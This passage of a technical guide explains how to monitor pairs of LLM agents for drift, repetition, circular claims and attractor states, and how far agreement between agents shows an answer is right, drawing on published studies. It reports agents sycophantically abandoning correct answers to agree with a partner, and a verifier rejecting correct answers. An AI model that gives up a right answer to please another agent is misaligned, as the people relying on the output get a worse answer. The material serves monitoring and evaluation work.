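Precision depends on how common drift is. A judge with the same recall and specificity would have a precision of 88% on a test set where half the comparisons drift. On the GPT-5.4-mini debates, where about one comparison in 600 had a spoiled answer, only about one alarm in 85 would be right. A designer should therefore be suspicious of any detector whose published precision comes from a balanced test set. The same judge also becomes less useful as the agents improve and drift less often.

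### Making the judge less noisy

The easiest improvement is to call the judge only when the answer field changes. A multiple-choice score can't fall while the chosen option stays the same, but DRIFTJudge's prompt doesn't allow a tie, so some of its false alarms may come from identical answers. With current models, the judge would seldom need to run. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, pairs that included GPT-5.6 models changed their chosen option in only 4–5% of comparisons between turns. Those questions asked for opinions, so the rate may differ for questions with correct answers.

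The same study shows that the tone of the messages is a poor guide to whether the answer is changing. The share of replies reporting strong agreement fell from 71–96% with friendly instructions to 10–19% with hostile ones. But in every set-up, over 90% of the members' final choices matched their initial ones.

How much suspicion a changed answer deserves depends on the agents. In the Llama debates on MMLU-Pro, 97 ended worse than round 1, about twice as many as the 45 that ended better. With GPT-5.4-mini, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong ten to one. A designer needs to count both kinds of change for the pair being monitored.

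The order of the answers can also affect the judge's verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested models that judged other agents' debates. The accuracy of a Gemma judge rose from 77.0% to 94.8% with the arguments in their original order, but fell to 29.3% with the order reversed. DRIFTJudge's prompt always puts the earlier answer first. Running the judge a second time with the answers swapped, and counting an alarm only if both verdicts favour the earlier answer, should remove many such errors.

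Its criteria also need changing for a pair that must be accurate. They include depth, creativity and level of detail, which may favour the elaboration that spoils a correct answer. The prompt could instead ask only which answer meets the task's requirements and which claim justifies the change. As with any judge, it is safer to use a different model from the agents.

### A checklist of requirements

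Before the exchange starts, the designer can list what any acceptable answer must satisfy, such as its unit, length, format and permitted options. The harness then tests each current answer against the list. For instruction-following tasks, the result can come close to the real score. Programs score IFEval by checking whether answers follow the instructions, so a monitor with the same checks could calculate FOCUS during the exchange, without an answer key.

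One task told the agents to repeat a question word for word and then name the actor who played Gandalf in *The Lord of the Rings*. They did this correctly in round 1. In round 2, one of them added that the actor had played two versions of the character, and the new answer opened with a numbered heading instead of the question and failed the task. A simple text comparison would have caught the change. In a biology debate, the agents changed the correct option B into a "B-variant" of their own. Checking the answer against the list of permitted options would have caught this.

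Some requirements need a judge because they concern meaning. *IDRAAK* (Ahir, 2026) compared ways of finding changed meanings in translated technical requirements. A single model call with six worked examples beat the structured and multi-step alternatives, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.983 on 890 artificial changes. That is a good reason to try a simple prompt before building anything more complex, though artificial changes may be easier to find than those that agents introduce during their own exchange.

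A wrong answer can meet every requirement on a checklist. In the tank problem, the wrong answer of 7.5 minutes is a number in the right unit for the right tank and pump.

### Embedding distance to the task

Embedding distance is the substitute that takes the least compute, but on its own it is nearly useless for tracking accuracy. Becker and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each round's three messages, measured the average's cosine similarity to the task description, and tracked how that similarity changed from round to round. On MMLU-Pro, that change had a rank correlation with FOCUS of 0.024, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

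In the tank problem, for example, the false statement "3 cubic metres are 300 litres" closely resembles the task, so its distance is small. Suppose the critic then explains that a cube ten centimetres wide holds one litre, and that a thousand such cubes fit in a cubic metre. That message mentions neither the pump nor the tank, so the distance rises while the pair is correcting its mistake.

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, studied about 2,100 conversations between people and an assistant. Drift from the user's stated goal helped to predict satisfaction in troubleshooting, but not in brainstorming. Across all tasks, users were on average more satisfied when the assistant's replies were further from the goal. Satisfaction isn't the same as accuracy, but the result suggests that distance from the goal isn't a fault in itself.

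Their study also gives a reason to keep the measure. In 68% of pairs, a model using only timing and embedding distances picked the conversation the user had rated higher. A language model reading the full text did so in 70%. Combining the two raised the figure to 80%, so the distances contained information the language model had missed.

Better reference texts may help. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for coding agents, compares each incoming prompt with examples of good and bad requests instead of a single task statement. Its accuracy depended more on the choice of examples than on the choice of embedding model. Every message in a self-prompting pair is a prompt, so a designer could build a similar set of examples from recorded exchanges.

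### Exploration that looks like drift

Agents sometimes have to try a less obvious approach to find a better answer. FOCUS can't distinguish a useful detour from a decline until the exchange recovers. Nearly half the drifting debates on IFEval and ETHICS recovered, so a monitor that stepped in at every fall would interrupt many exchanges that would have recovered without help.

The fixed fields can help separate the two. If the messages move away from the task while the current answer stays the same, the detour has used tokens but done no harm yet. It has been useful if it adds a claim that the harness can check, as the litre cubes do. If another round adds no new claim, the agents may simply be repeating themselves. A new answer is suspicious if it rests on no new claim, or only on a claim from memory.

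### Detectors trained for the job

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for goal drift, which it defines as an agent pursuing its immediate subgoal at the expense of the overall task. One of the paper's examples is a verifier that keeps rejecting correct answers because its role is to accept only what is beyond doubt. The critic in a writer–critic pair could easily do the same.

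Their "steering agent" first makes a check that takes little compute. The agent reads the task and the recent work, and the software compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next token. If "yes" is probable enough, the agent reasons at length and intervenes. In training, the researchers stopped recorded runs at various points, tried several interventions at each, and compared the final scores with those of runs left alone. They trained the check to rank the points by how much an intervention changed the outcome. It therefore predicts where an intervention will make a difference, which is more useful to a monitor than knowing only that drift has occurred.

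In a system of five agents that answered questions by searching, a supervisor improved the average score only after it was trained. The untrained supervisor lowered the score by 1.04 points when it stepped in at about a quarter of the turns. When it stepped in at every handover between agents, the score fell by 7.14 points and the number of turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1. The trained supervisor raised the score by 3.90 and 5.34 points, respectively. The gain came mainly from questions that need several linked searches, and scores fell on two of the three sets of simpler questions.

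These results come from search tasks and fairly small models, so the effect sizes may not carry over. They are consistent with the DRIFTJudge result that an off-the-shelf model asked to watch for drift interferes too often.

Timing also makes detection harder. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) examined failed dialogues and agent runs and found that only a small fraction of turns, mostly late ones, had much to do with the failure. An early alarm is therefore based on little evidence, and waiting for more leaves less time to act.

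Near-perfect results usually come from easier tests. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) reports a detector based on token statistics that caught every contradiction, topic shift and irrelevant remark the researchers inserted into its test conversations. The invented report on school fights differed from these faults because it fitted smoothly into the discussion.

### A working order for the checks

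Given these error rates, the monitor should run the cheap and dependable checks on every round and keep the judge for the rounds that need it:

1. Compare the new answer field with the previous one, and test it against the checklist.
2. If the answer has changed, list the claims that were added or dropped, and send any new calculation or claim from memory to an external check.
3. If those checks don't settle the matter, ask the judge to compare the two answers in both orders.
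4. Record the embedding distance each round, and use a sharp rise only as a reason to call the judge.

The right response to an alarm depends on the alarm's precision. If six alarms in seven are false, as with DRIFTJudge, an alarm justifies rerunning a calculation or looking up a source, but not discarding the round. These checks take little effort and can't spoil a good answer. Becker and colleagues tested stronger responses, regenerating the round and adding an agent that advises the others, but after a false alarm either could spoil a good answer.

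## Detecting repetition and circular argument

An exchange can stop making progress without drifting. The agents stay on the task and the current answer may not change, but each round uses more compute than the last and adds nothing. Lack of progress was also the fault experts marked most often in drifting debates, so a loop may come shortly before a worse answer. Loops take four forms, and a check that finds one can miss the others.

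| Pattern | In the tank problem | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | The critic sends the same objection in the same words every round | Word sequences that already occur in the log |
| Alternation | The answer goes 75, 7.5, 75, 7.5 | A list of past answers, and the distance to the message two turns back |
| Circular support | The volume proves the filling time, and the filling time proves the volume | A graph of claims |
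| Attractor | The agents end up congratulating each other, as they do on every other task | Comparison with late messages from other exchanges |

### Repeated wording

To find repeated wording, a program cuts each message into overlapping sequences of *n* words and looks for each sequence in the earlier messages. If *G*ₜ is the set of sequences in message *t*, the repeated share is

*R*ₜ = |*G*ₜ ∩ (*G*₁ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₜ₋₁)| / |*G*ₜ|

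A share of 0 means all the wording is new, and a share of 1 means every sequence has appeared before. The program should read only the free message, because the role line and the claim list are meant to repeat.

Two models can easily fall into repetition when they receive no other input. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 billion). Mistral continued a seed sentence, Llama continued Mistral's text, and so on for 25 rounds. Neither model had a task, a role or any instructions, and each read only its partner's last output, which was limited to 50 tokens. The 50 seed sentences came from news articles, novels, Wikipedia, scientific papers and GPT-4o. In 35 of the 50 conversations, the pair began to repeat itself, sometimes early and sometimes only in the last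 few rounds, and usually continued to the end once it started. Some of the other 15 conversations wandered far from their subject, in a few cases switching abruptly to code or lists of numbers.

One conversation began with train stations at night and soon reached "I like to go to the local library", followed by the same sentence about the bank, the bookshop and so on. Whether a detector catches this loop depends on the length of the sequences it compares. The sentence has eight words and only the last changes, so every eight-word sequence contains a new place and a detector with *n* = 8 finds nothing. With *n* = 5, three of the eight sequences that start in each sentence recur. Shorter sequences catch more loops but also pick up stock phrases, so it makes sense to raise an alarm only when the repeated share stays high for several messages. The program should also check for repetition within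 each message, because a list like this can fill a single message.

These were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, so the rate of 35 in 50 is weak evidence about current pairs that are given a task. The automatic detector Maiti and colleagues used is easier to reuse. It raises an alarm when the distance between consecutive messages stays below a cutoff for three messages in a row. Embedding distance gave the clearest signal of the four measures they tried. They chose the cutoffs by comparison with runs they had labelled by hand, and they report no error rate for new runs.

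Repeated wording is also a late sign of circular argument. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) shows cases in which a single model's reasoning was repeating the same ideas well before it repeated exact tokens. A word-sequence detector takes little enough compute to run on every message, but the monitor can't rely on it alone.

### When repetition accompanies a right answer

Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, gave their pairs a real task and much more time. In their Fibonacci game experiment, a Designer made suggestions and a Programmer wrote the code. The whole task was "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci". The researchers ran each of the 12 pairs twice, with a high cap of 10,000 iterations to see which pairs would keep talking.

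| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct program from the first iteration to the last | 1 |
| Correct program at first, then lost for good | 3 |
| Never a correct program | 8 |

The successful pair was two copies of the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The three pairs that lost a correct program did so after 3, 21 and 69 iterations. No pair that began with a wrong program later found a correct one, which is another reason to stop a failing exchange.

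Eight pairs repeated themselves, and three of those that included DeepSeek-R1 did so for 7,655 to 9,730 iterations. The researchers count any repetition as echoing, not only the loss of a role. Four pairs lapsed into shallow talk such as "It's happening! Let's ride this momentum!" Gemma 3, paired with itself, ended by exchanging farewells.

The successful pair was among those that repeated themselves most, with 7,655 repetitive iterations, and for long stretches the Programmer copied the Designer's text word for word. Only 3.29% of the pair's turns contained code that compiled, mostly because the agents were passing each other instructions for compiling the program they already had. Two other pairs, Qwen3 with itself and Llama 3.2 with itself, produced code that always compiled but was never the right program. A repetition alarm is therefore a reason to end the exchange, but not evidence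 that the answer is right or wrong.

The study used a single open-ended task, and the researchers had to decide what counts as a Fibonacci game. They also can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1 succeeded because of its reasoning training or its size.

A word-sequence detector can miss shallow talk and farewells because agents can phrase them in many ways. Checking the claim list is simpler. If two rounds pass without a new claim, a new objection or a changed answer, the agents are no longer working on the task, even if their wording varies.

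### Answers and messages that alternate

The harness stores every past answer in the form that the answer field requires. To detect alternation, it checks after each round whether the current answer appeared earlier, with a different answer in between. One such return, as in 75, 7.5, 75, may only mean that the pair corrected a mistake. The series 75, 7.5, 75, 7.5 contains two returns and no new value since the second round. If the claims haven't changed either, the pair is arguing in a circle.

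The monitor needs a separate list of each agent's answers. If both agents revise at the same time, the writer may adopt the critic's 7.5 just as the critic adopts the writer's 75, and they can then swap answers every round and keep disagreeing. A record that doesn't show which agent gave which answer would contain 75 and 7.5 every round, so it wouldn't reveal the swaps.

How likely the agents are to stay in a loop depends on what their prompts contain. If the harness sends only the task, the claim list and the last message, the next prompt will be identical to an earlier one whenever the same claims and message recur. With the temperature near zero, the loop will then probably continue. If the prompts contain the whole transcript, no prompt repeats exactly, so the agents may still break out.

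An answer list can't detect an argument that goes back and forth while both answers stay fixed. For that, the monitor compares each message's embedding **e**ₜ with earlier ones:

*d*ₖ(*t*) = 1 − cos(**e**ₜ, **e**ₜ₋ₖ)

Here *k* is the number of turns between the two messages. Suppose the writer defends 75, the critic defends 7.5, and each restates its case every round. Consecutive messages come from agents with different positions, so *d*₁ stays at 0.40 and the exchange looks like a lively discussion. But the message two turns back is the same agent's previous one, and *d*₂ is only 0.02. A check of consecutive messages misses this loop. For the swapping agents, the check must compare messages four turns apart, because each agent returns to its old position after two rounds.

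Cycles of this kind also appear without any dispute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 steps. They expected growing variety, but the models soon moved back and forth between two similar versions. In one example, the seventh and ninth versions called the filibuster "a safeguard", while the eighth called it "a protection". The researchers measured the cycle with the score

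τ = 1 − (1 / (*M* − 2)) × Σ *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂), summed from *i* = 3 to *M*

where *T*ᵢ is the *i*-th version, *M* is the number of versions and *d* is the edit distance, meaning the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 on paragraphs. Versions two steps apart therefore differed by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.68 between a text and a direct paraphrase of it.

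The monitor needs both distances to identify alternation, because τ is also high, at exactly 1, when a text has stopped changing. The agents are alternating if only *d*₂ is near zero, and sending each other the same thing if *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both near zero.

The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated between four models and when they varied the prompt, so a pair of different models can also fall into them. They also appeared in other tasks that a model can easily undo, such as translating a text back and forth (0.87) and polishing it (0.86). A critic tends to ask for polishing when it has found no real errors. When the model also saw the version before last and had to produce something different from both, the cycle grew from two steps to three. A detector that looks only two steps back would miss this longer cycle, so it is better to keep the full list. The cycles were probably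 stronger because the researchers continued from the most probable of ten candidates at each step. Picking a candidate at random weakened them.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), Tacheny tracked similar loops using embeddings. A loop is contractive if it settles in one region of meaning, oscillatory if it moves between several, and exploratory if it never settles. The test used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, one starting sentence and 50 iterations. Paraphrasing was contractive, and repeatedly summarising and negating the sentence was exploratory. No loop was oscillatory. This is consistent with the paraphrase cycles, because alternating between two wordings of the same thought changes the embedding very little, even when edit distance shows the alternation.

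Tacheny's detector treats a run of messages as one cluster if neighbouring messages have a similarity of at least 0.8 and all of them stay within a set radius of the cluster's centre. It tolerates two violations in a row, so a single odd message doesn't end the cluster. The number of clusters depends on the radius. The paraphrasing run formed five clusters with a radius of 0.1, two with 0.2 and one with 0.3.

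The neighbour rule also misses loops that strictly alternate between two distant messages. Every step breaks the rule, so the detector finds no cluster and the loop looks exploratory. Running the detector separately on each agent's messages solves this in a self-prompting pair, because an agent that keeps restating its case then forms its own cluster.

### Claims that support only each other

An argument can be circular even though no sentence repeats and the answer never changes. Suppose the writer says that the tank holds 300 litres and divides by 40 to get 7.5 minutes. The critic checks this by multiplying 40 by 7.5, gets 300, and reports that the volume is confirmed. The claim list now reads:

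```
P1  the pump moves 40 litres a minute   source: task
P2  filling takes 7.5 minutes           source: calculation (P1, P3)
P3  the tank holds 300 litres           source: calculation (P1, P2)
```

Both calculations are correct, so rerunning them does not reveal the error. The argument is circular because the filling time was calculated from the volume and the volume from the filling time. The figure of 300 litres was originally labelled as a claim from memory, but the critic's calculation replaced that label. The harness should therefore keep a claim's old sources when it adds new ones.

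To find the circle, a program treats the list as a graph. Each claim is a point, with an arrow to every claim it supports. The program then works through four steps:

1. Mark every claim that it finds in the task statement or that has passed an external check.
2. Mark any claim that has at least one argument whose premises all carry marks, provided that any calculation in the argument reruns correctly.
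3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds no new marks.
4. Search the unmarked claims for groups in which every claim supports every other, directly or through a chain. Graph theory calls such a group a strongly connected component.

In the example, step 1 marks P1. P2 and P3 can each be marked only after the other, so step 4 returns them as a circle. If the task had stated a volume of 300 litres, step 1 would have marked P3 and step 2 would have marked P2, and the critic's multiplication would have been a harmless check. A cycle is therefore a fault only when none of its claims has evidence from outside the cycle. Unmarked claims that aren't in a circle usually rest on something from memory.

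Asking a judge model whether the argument is circular would be simpler, but less reliable, than checking a graph of the argument with a program. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compared a language model with an exact program on 112 argument graphs that people had drawn from short texts, and on versions of 70 of them with a support cycle added. The program finds every cycle by design. The model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, found 97% of the added cycles, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%) and changed its verdict on 6.2% when it saw the same graph three times. It took nearly three seconds per graph, compared with about a millisecond for the program. These graphs had only three to ten points, and earlier research cited in the paper found that models get worse at such tasks as graphs grow.

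The cycle search belongs in code, but its results depend on the accuracy of the graph. If one agent writes "the tank holds 300 litres" and the other writes "the tank's capacity is 0.3 cubic metres", the program treats them as unrelated claims and may miss the circle. A language model is better suited to matching claims that mean the same thing. An agent can also leave out a premise or name the wrong one. A marked claim has a chain of support leading back to evidence, but it may still be false, because an agent can draw a false conclusion from true premises.

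### Attractors

An attractor is a kind of content or style that exchanges settle into from many different starting points. In the best-known example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in conversation with itself, and more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary (Ko and Geiping, 2026, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*). Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

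Newer models from several companies do the same. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic phase within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judge that assigned the phases, so the exact boundaries may be imprecise.

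A pair with a definite task has less reason to fall into repetition while work remains. The risk probably rises once the agents have settled the question and the harness keeps prompting them, as in the CAMEL conversations where the agents kept thanking each other.

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates instead of free conversation. Pairs of agents argued for and against 20 controversial proposals for 20 turns each. The researchers embedded every message and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that the result reflected the speaker more than the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the embeddings started in a region common to all the models and then moved towards a region characteristic of that model.

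They measured how far apart these regions lie with a basin separation score. For a model *A*, the score is the average squared distance between *A*'s final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of *A*'s final messages. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and the researchers take any value above 1 as a sign of separation.

That threshold is too low. If *W* is the spread (the average squared distance from the centre) and *D* is the distance between the two centres, the score works out as

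*S* = 1 + *W*(*B*) / *W*(*A*) + *D*² / *W*(*A*)

None of these terms can be negative, so the score cannot fall below 1. Two models with equal spread and the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The control runs provide better evidence, because debates with new random seeds ended in similar regions and the models still separated when neither agent had a side to defend.

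Models also differ in how strongly they influence each other. In mixed pairs, the researchers measured how far each model's last message moved from its usual endpoint (0) towards its partner's (1). Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.665. Claude Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. On average, the two endpoints in a mixed pair were 23.6% closer than when each model debated itself.

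This suggests giving the critic's role to the model whose style changes less, since a critic that adopts the writer's style may also adopt its conclusions. But these proposals had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model that keeps its style also resists false claims.

An attractor is a pattern that exchanges on different subjects converge on, so a monitor can't identify one from a single exchange. The designer can look for one in advance by running the pair on a few dozen unrelated tasks, for more rounds than the tasks need. A program removes the fixed fields from the messages and calculates, for each round, the average embedding distance between messages from different tasks. If that distance falls over the rounds, the exchanges are becoming alike whatever their subject, and the designer stores the late messages. In a live exchange, the monitor raises an alarm when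 several messages in a row add no new claim and resemble the stored messages more than they resemble the opening of their own exchange. This adapts a method that Ko and Geiping used to analyse finished debates, so its false-alarm rate in live use is unknown.

### Loops without a limit in the software

All these detectors can fail, so the software needs a hard limit that doesn't depend on them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that lack one. Its tool turns each project into a graph of model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents, and looks for strongly connected components, as the claim check does. It then tests whether a fixed limit covers each loop.

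| Stage | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the code analysis | 340 | 264 |
| Reported after a language model filtered them | 74 | – |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 68 | 47 |

The 68 confirmed loops affect about 0.7% of the projects. This is a minimum, because reviewers read only what the tool reported, and the tool can't detect loops in which the agents merely talk without making progress. Reviewers confirmed a loop if they found no effective limit in the code, even if they hadn't seen it run forever. Fourteen of the loops were conversations between agents with no limit on the number of turns.

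Many of these programs did have a way to stop, but it depended on the model to stop requesting tools or on an agent to send an end-of-task marker. If that never happens, the loop can run indefinitely. Hou and colleagues count only limits that apply whatever the model writes, such as a maximum number of turns or a timeout.

The limit must also apply to the whole loop, including restarts. A pair capped at ten rounds can still run all night if another program keeps rejecting its answer and restarting it.

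## Judging whether agreement means the answer is right

The harness can detect agreement by comparing two answer fields, but the value of that agreement depends on how the agents reached it. A shared answer is stronger evidence than one agent's answer if the agents worked separately, but not if one copied the other.

### What an agreement is worth

Suppose a question has four options, and each agent is right 70% of the time when it works alone. Its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, 10% on each. If the agents err independently, both choose the right option with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. They choose the same wrong option with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03. They therefore agree on 52% of questions, and the share of agreed answers that are right is

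0.49 / (0.49 + 0.03) ≈ 94%

If the second agent copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise answers independently, both are right with probability 0.7*c* + 0.49(1 − *c*), and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.3*c* + 0.03(1 − *c*).

| How often the second agent copies | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52% | 94% |
| Half the time | 76% | 78% |
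| Always | 100% | 70% |

When the agents copy each other more, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. A high agreement rate alone is therefore no reason to trust the answer.

Agents can also share errors without seeing each other's work. If one wrong option attracts every error, both agents choose it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and only 84% of agreed answers are right. Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose each agent is right on 95% of the easier half of the questions and 45% of the harder half, which still averages 70%. Then 92% of agreed answers are right overall, but only 67% are right on the harder half. A designer who measures only the average would trust agreement too much on the harder questions.

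An exchange also produces agreement where there was none. With independent errors, the agents start with different answers on 48% of questions. On 42% of all questions one of them is right, and on the other 6% neither is. If one agent, chosen at random, always adopts the other's answer, the pair ends up right on half of that 42%, or 21% of all questions. An agreement reached this way is right only 21/48 = 44% of the time, compared with 94% when both agents started with the same answer. Every question ends in agreement, but total accuracy is 49% + 21% = 70%, the same as one agent alone. When one of the two answers is right, the exchange improves accuracy only if the wrong agent switches more often than the right one.

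### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, each agent has a weight for every option. The agent's belief in an option is that option's weight divided by the total, which is also the probability that it gives that option as its answer. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws an answer using those probabilities. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an option's weight for every agent that chose it, including itself.

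Take two identical agents with a weight of 0.7 on the right option and 0.1 on each of the others. After one exchange, the total weight is 3, and the outcomes are:

| First answers | Probability | New belief in the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.49 | (0.7 + 2) / 3 = 0.90 |
| One right | 0.42 | (0.7 + 1) / 3 = 0.57 |
| Neither right | 0.09 | 0.7 / 3 = 0.23 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by probability, is 0.70, as before. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities with this property: given everything that has happened so far, the expected next value equals the current one. A gambler's money in a fair game is a standard example. The proof takes one line. If the total weight is *S*, the belief is *p*, and the agent sees *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, the expected new belief is

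(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

The proof requires each agent's belief in the right option to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. Identical agents that all see each other meet this condition. Choi and colleagues studied agents that all reply at once and left turn-taking for later work. The same arithmetic applies to a pair that takes turns if both start at 70%, because each update then averages quantities whose expected value is 70%.

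When the agents are unequal, the stronger one loses as much as the weaker one gains. If they start at 90% and 50%, with total weights of 1, one exchange is expected to bring them to 77% and 63%.

In this model, one exchange still raises the chance that the identical agents give the same answer, from 52% to 63%, although each agent remains right 70% of the time. The share of agreed answers that are right falls from 94% to 86%. So talking can make a pair look more certain without making either agent more accurate.

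### How well the model fits

Choi and colleagues tested five agents, all copies of one model, on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common sense. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote on their answers after debate.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
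| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

With three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, voting and debate never differed by more than about 1.5 points.

The researchers also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds of debate. It stayed nearly constant on most benchmarks, as a martingale would, but on formal logic Qwen fell steadily from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series seem to start after the first exchange, because a single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time on arithmetic, while the first value in the debate series is 54.0%. If so, the agents lost far more accuracy in that exchange than in the later rounds, when accuracy barely changed. The martingale model is a useful baseline for agents that only count opinions, but real agents can do worse.

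Agents can also do better than the model predicts, because the model doesn't account for the content of their messages and gives a careful derivation the same weight as a bare guess. If right answers come with better arguments and therefore count double, the expected belief in the example above rises from 70% to 77% after one exchange. If wrong answers count double, perhaps because the agents giving them sound more confident, it falls to 63%. Whether debate helps therefore depends on whether the more persuasive agent tends to be right.

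Several later papers build on this point. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round if agents weigh each other's answers by confidence and tend to be more confident when they are right. More varied first answers also raise the initial chance of success. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar rise for agents trained so that their own critique of the discussion favours the truth. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, one leader keeps control of the answer while the others send it targeted criticism, so the agents no longer influence each other equally. A writer and critic have much the same structure.

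All of these results assume that some signal in the exchange tracks the truth. New evidence can provide one: an agent that runs a calculation or opens a document can learn something it couldn't learn by counting earlier opinions. The proof also requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't apply to open-ended writing, as *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes. Debate might therefore improve open-ended writing, but this limit on the proof doesn't show that it does.

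### Similar models and shared misconceptions

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) explains why copies of one model tend to settle on whatever most of them said first. It assumes that a model reading a question and some replies first infers a concept, such as the rule that the question tests, and then answers from that concept. The model gives each possible concept a weight, and each reply multiplies that weight by the probability of seeing the reply if the concept were right.

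In the tank problem, suppose an agent initially considers the correct conversion three times as likely as the false one of 100 litres to a cubic metre. A reply that would be twice as likely if the false conversion were right reduces the odds from 3:1 to 3:2. A similar reply from another agent reduces them to 3:4, so the first agent now favours the false conversion. This calculation counts the replies as independent evidence, although both may come from the same gap in the training data.

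Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that a round changes their most likely concept approaches zero. They also prove that as the number of similar replies grows, those replies alone come to determine the next answer. Both theorems describe a limit with very many agents or replies, so they apply only loosely to a pair. Without relying on such a limit, they also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding other models may not fix this, because their training data overlap.

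In an experiment that showed models 11 replies and varied how many gave a particular answer, the models were more likely to repeat that answer the more often it appeared. On three of the four benchmarks, debate also helped less when the first replies were more similar. The exception was arithmetic, where embeddings of different calculations look alike whether or not the calculations agree.

For two copies of one model, the 94% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore an upper limit that the pair is unlikely to reach. The designer can measure the actual figure by running the pair on tasks with known answers and counting how often matching first answers are right. It is best to do this separately for each type of task, since a pair may share a misconception about unit conversion but not about history.

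### Agents that abandon right answers

Conformity can make an answer less accurate even when the agents started with different answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports debates among teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents gave their first answers, then debated for two rounds. The researchers used 100 questions per task and repeated the test with five random seeds. The table shows the accuracy of each team's majority vote before and after debate.

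| Team | Common sense | MMLU (exam questions) | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6% | 61.6 → 57.8% | 87.6 → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of ten teams and three tasks. Many of these differences are small compared with standard errors of up to about four points, but every team lost accuracy on the common-sense questions. Agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

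An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. In a pair, both agents are in that position whenever they disagree, although each faces one opponent instead of two. Social pressure may not explain the whole effect, since when only one agent has the right answer, the question is probably hard and that agent was probably unsure anyway. The agents may also have changed their answers because they were prompted for an "updated answer" and given the other agents' reasoning as advice.

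Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This didn't noticeably reduce the number of correct answers they abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. Adding a line about valuing accuracy to the prompt therefore probably won't stop agents from abandoning correct answers.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) has the most relevant figures for a pair. It studthe effects of sycophancy between agents, where an agent puts agreeing with its partner ahead of its assigned task. Pairs built from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B debated for five rounds. The last column covers questions on which exactly one agent was right at the start.

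| Pair | Task | Better model alone | Pair after debate | Ended with both agents right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 66.6% | 37% |
| Two Llama | MMLU-Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 38% |
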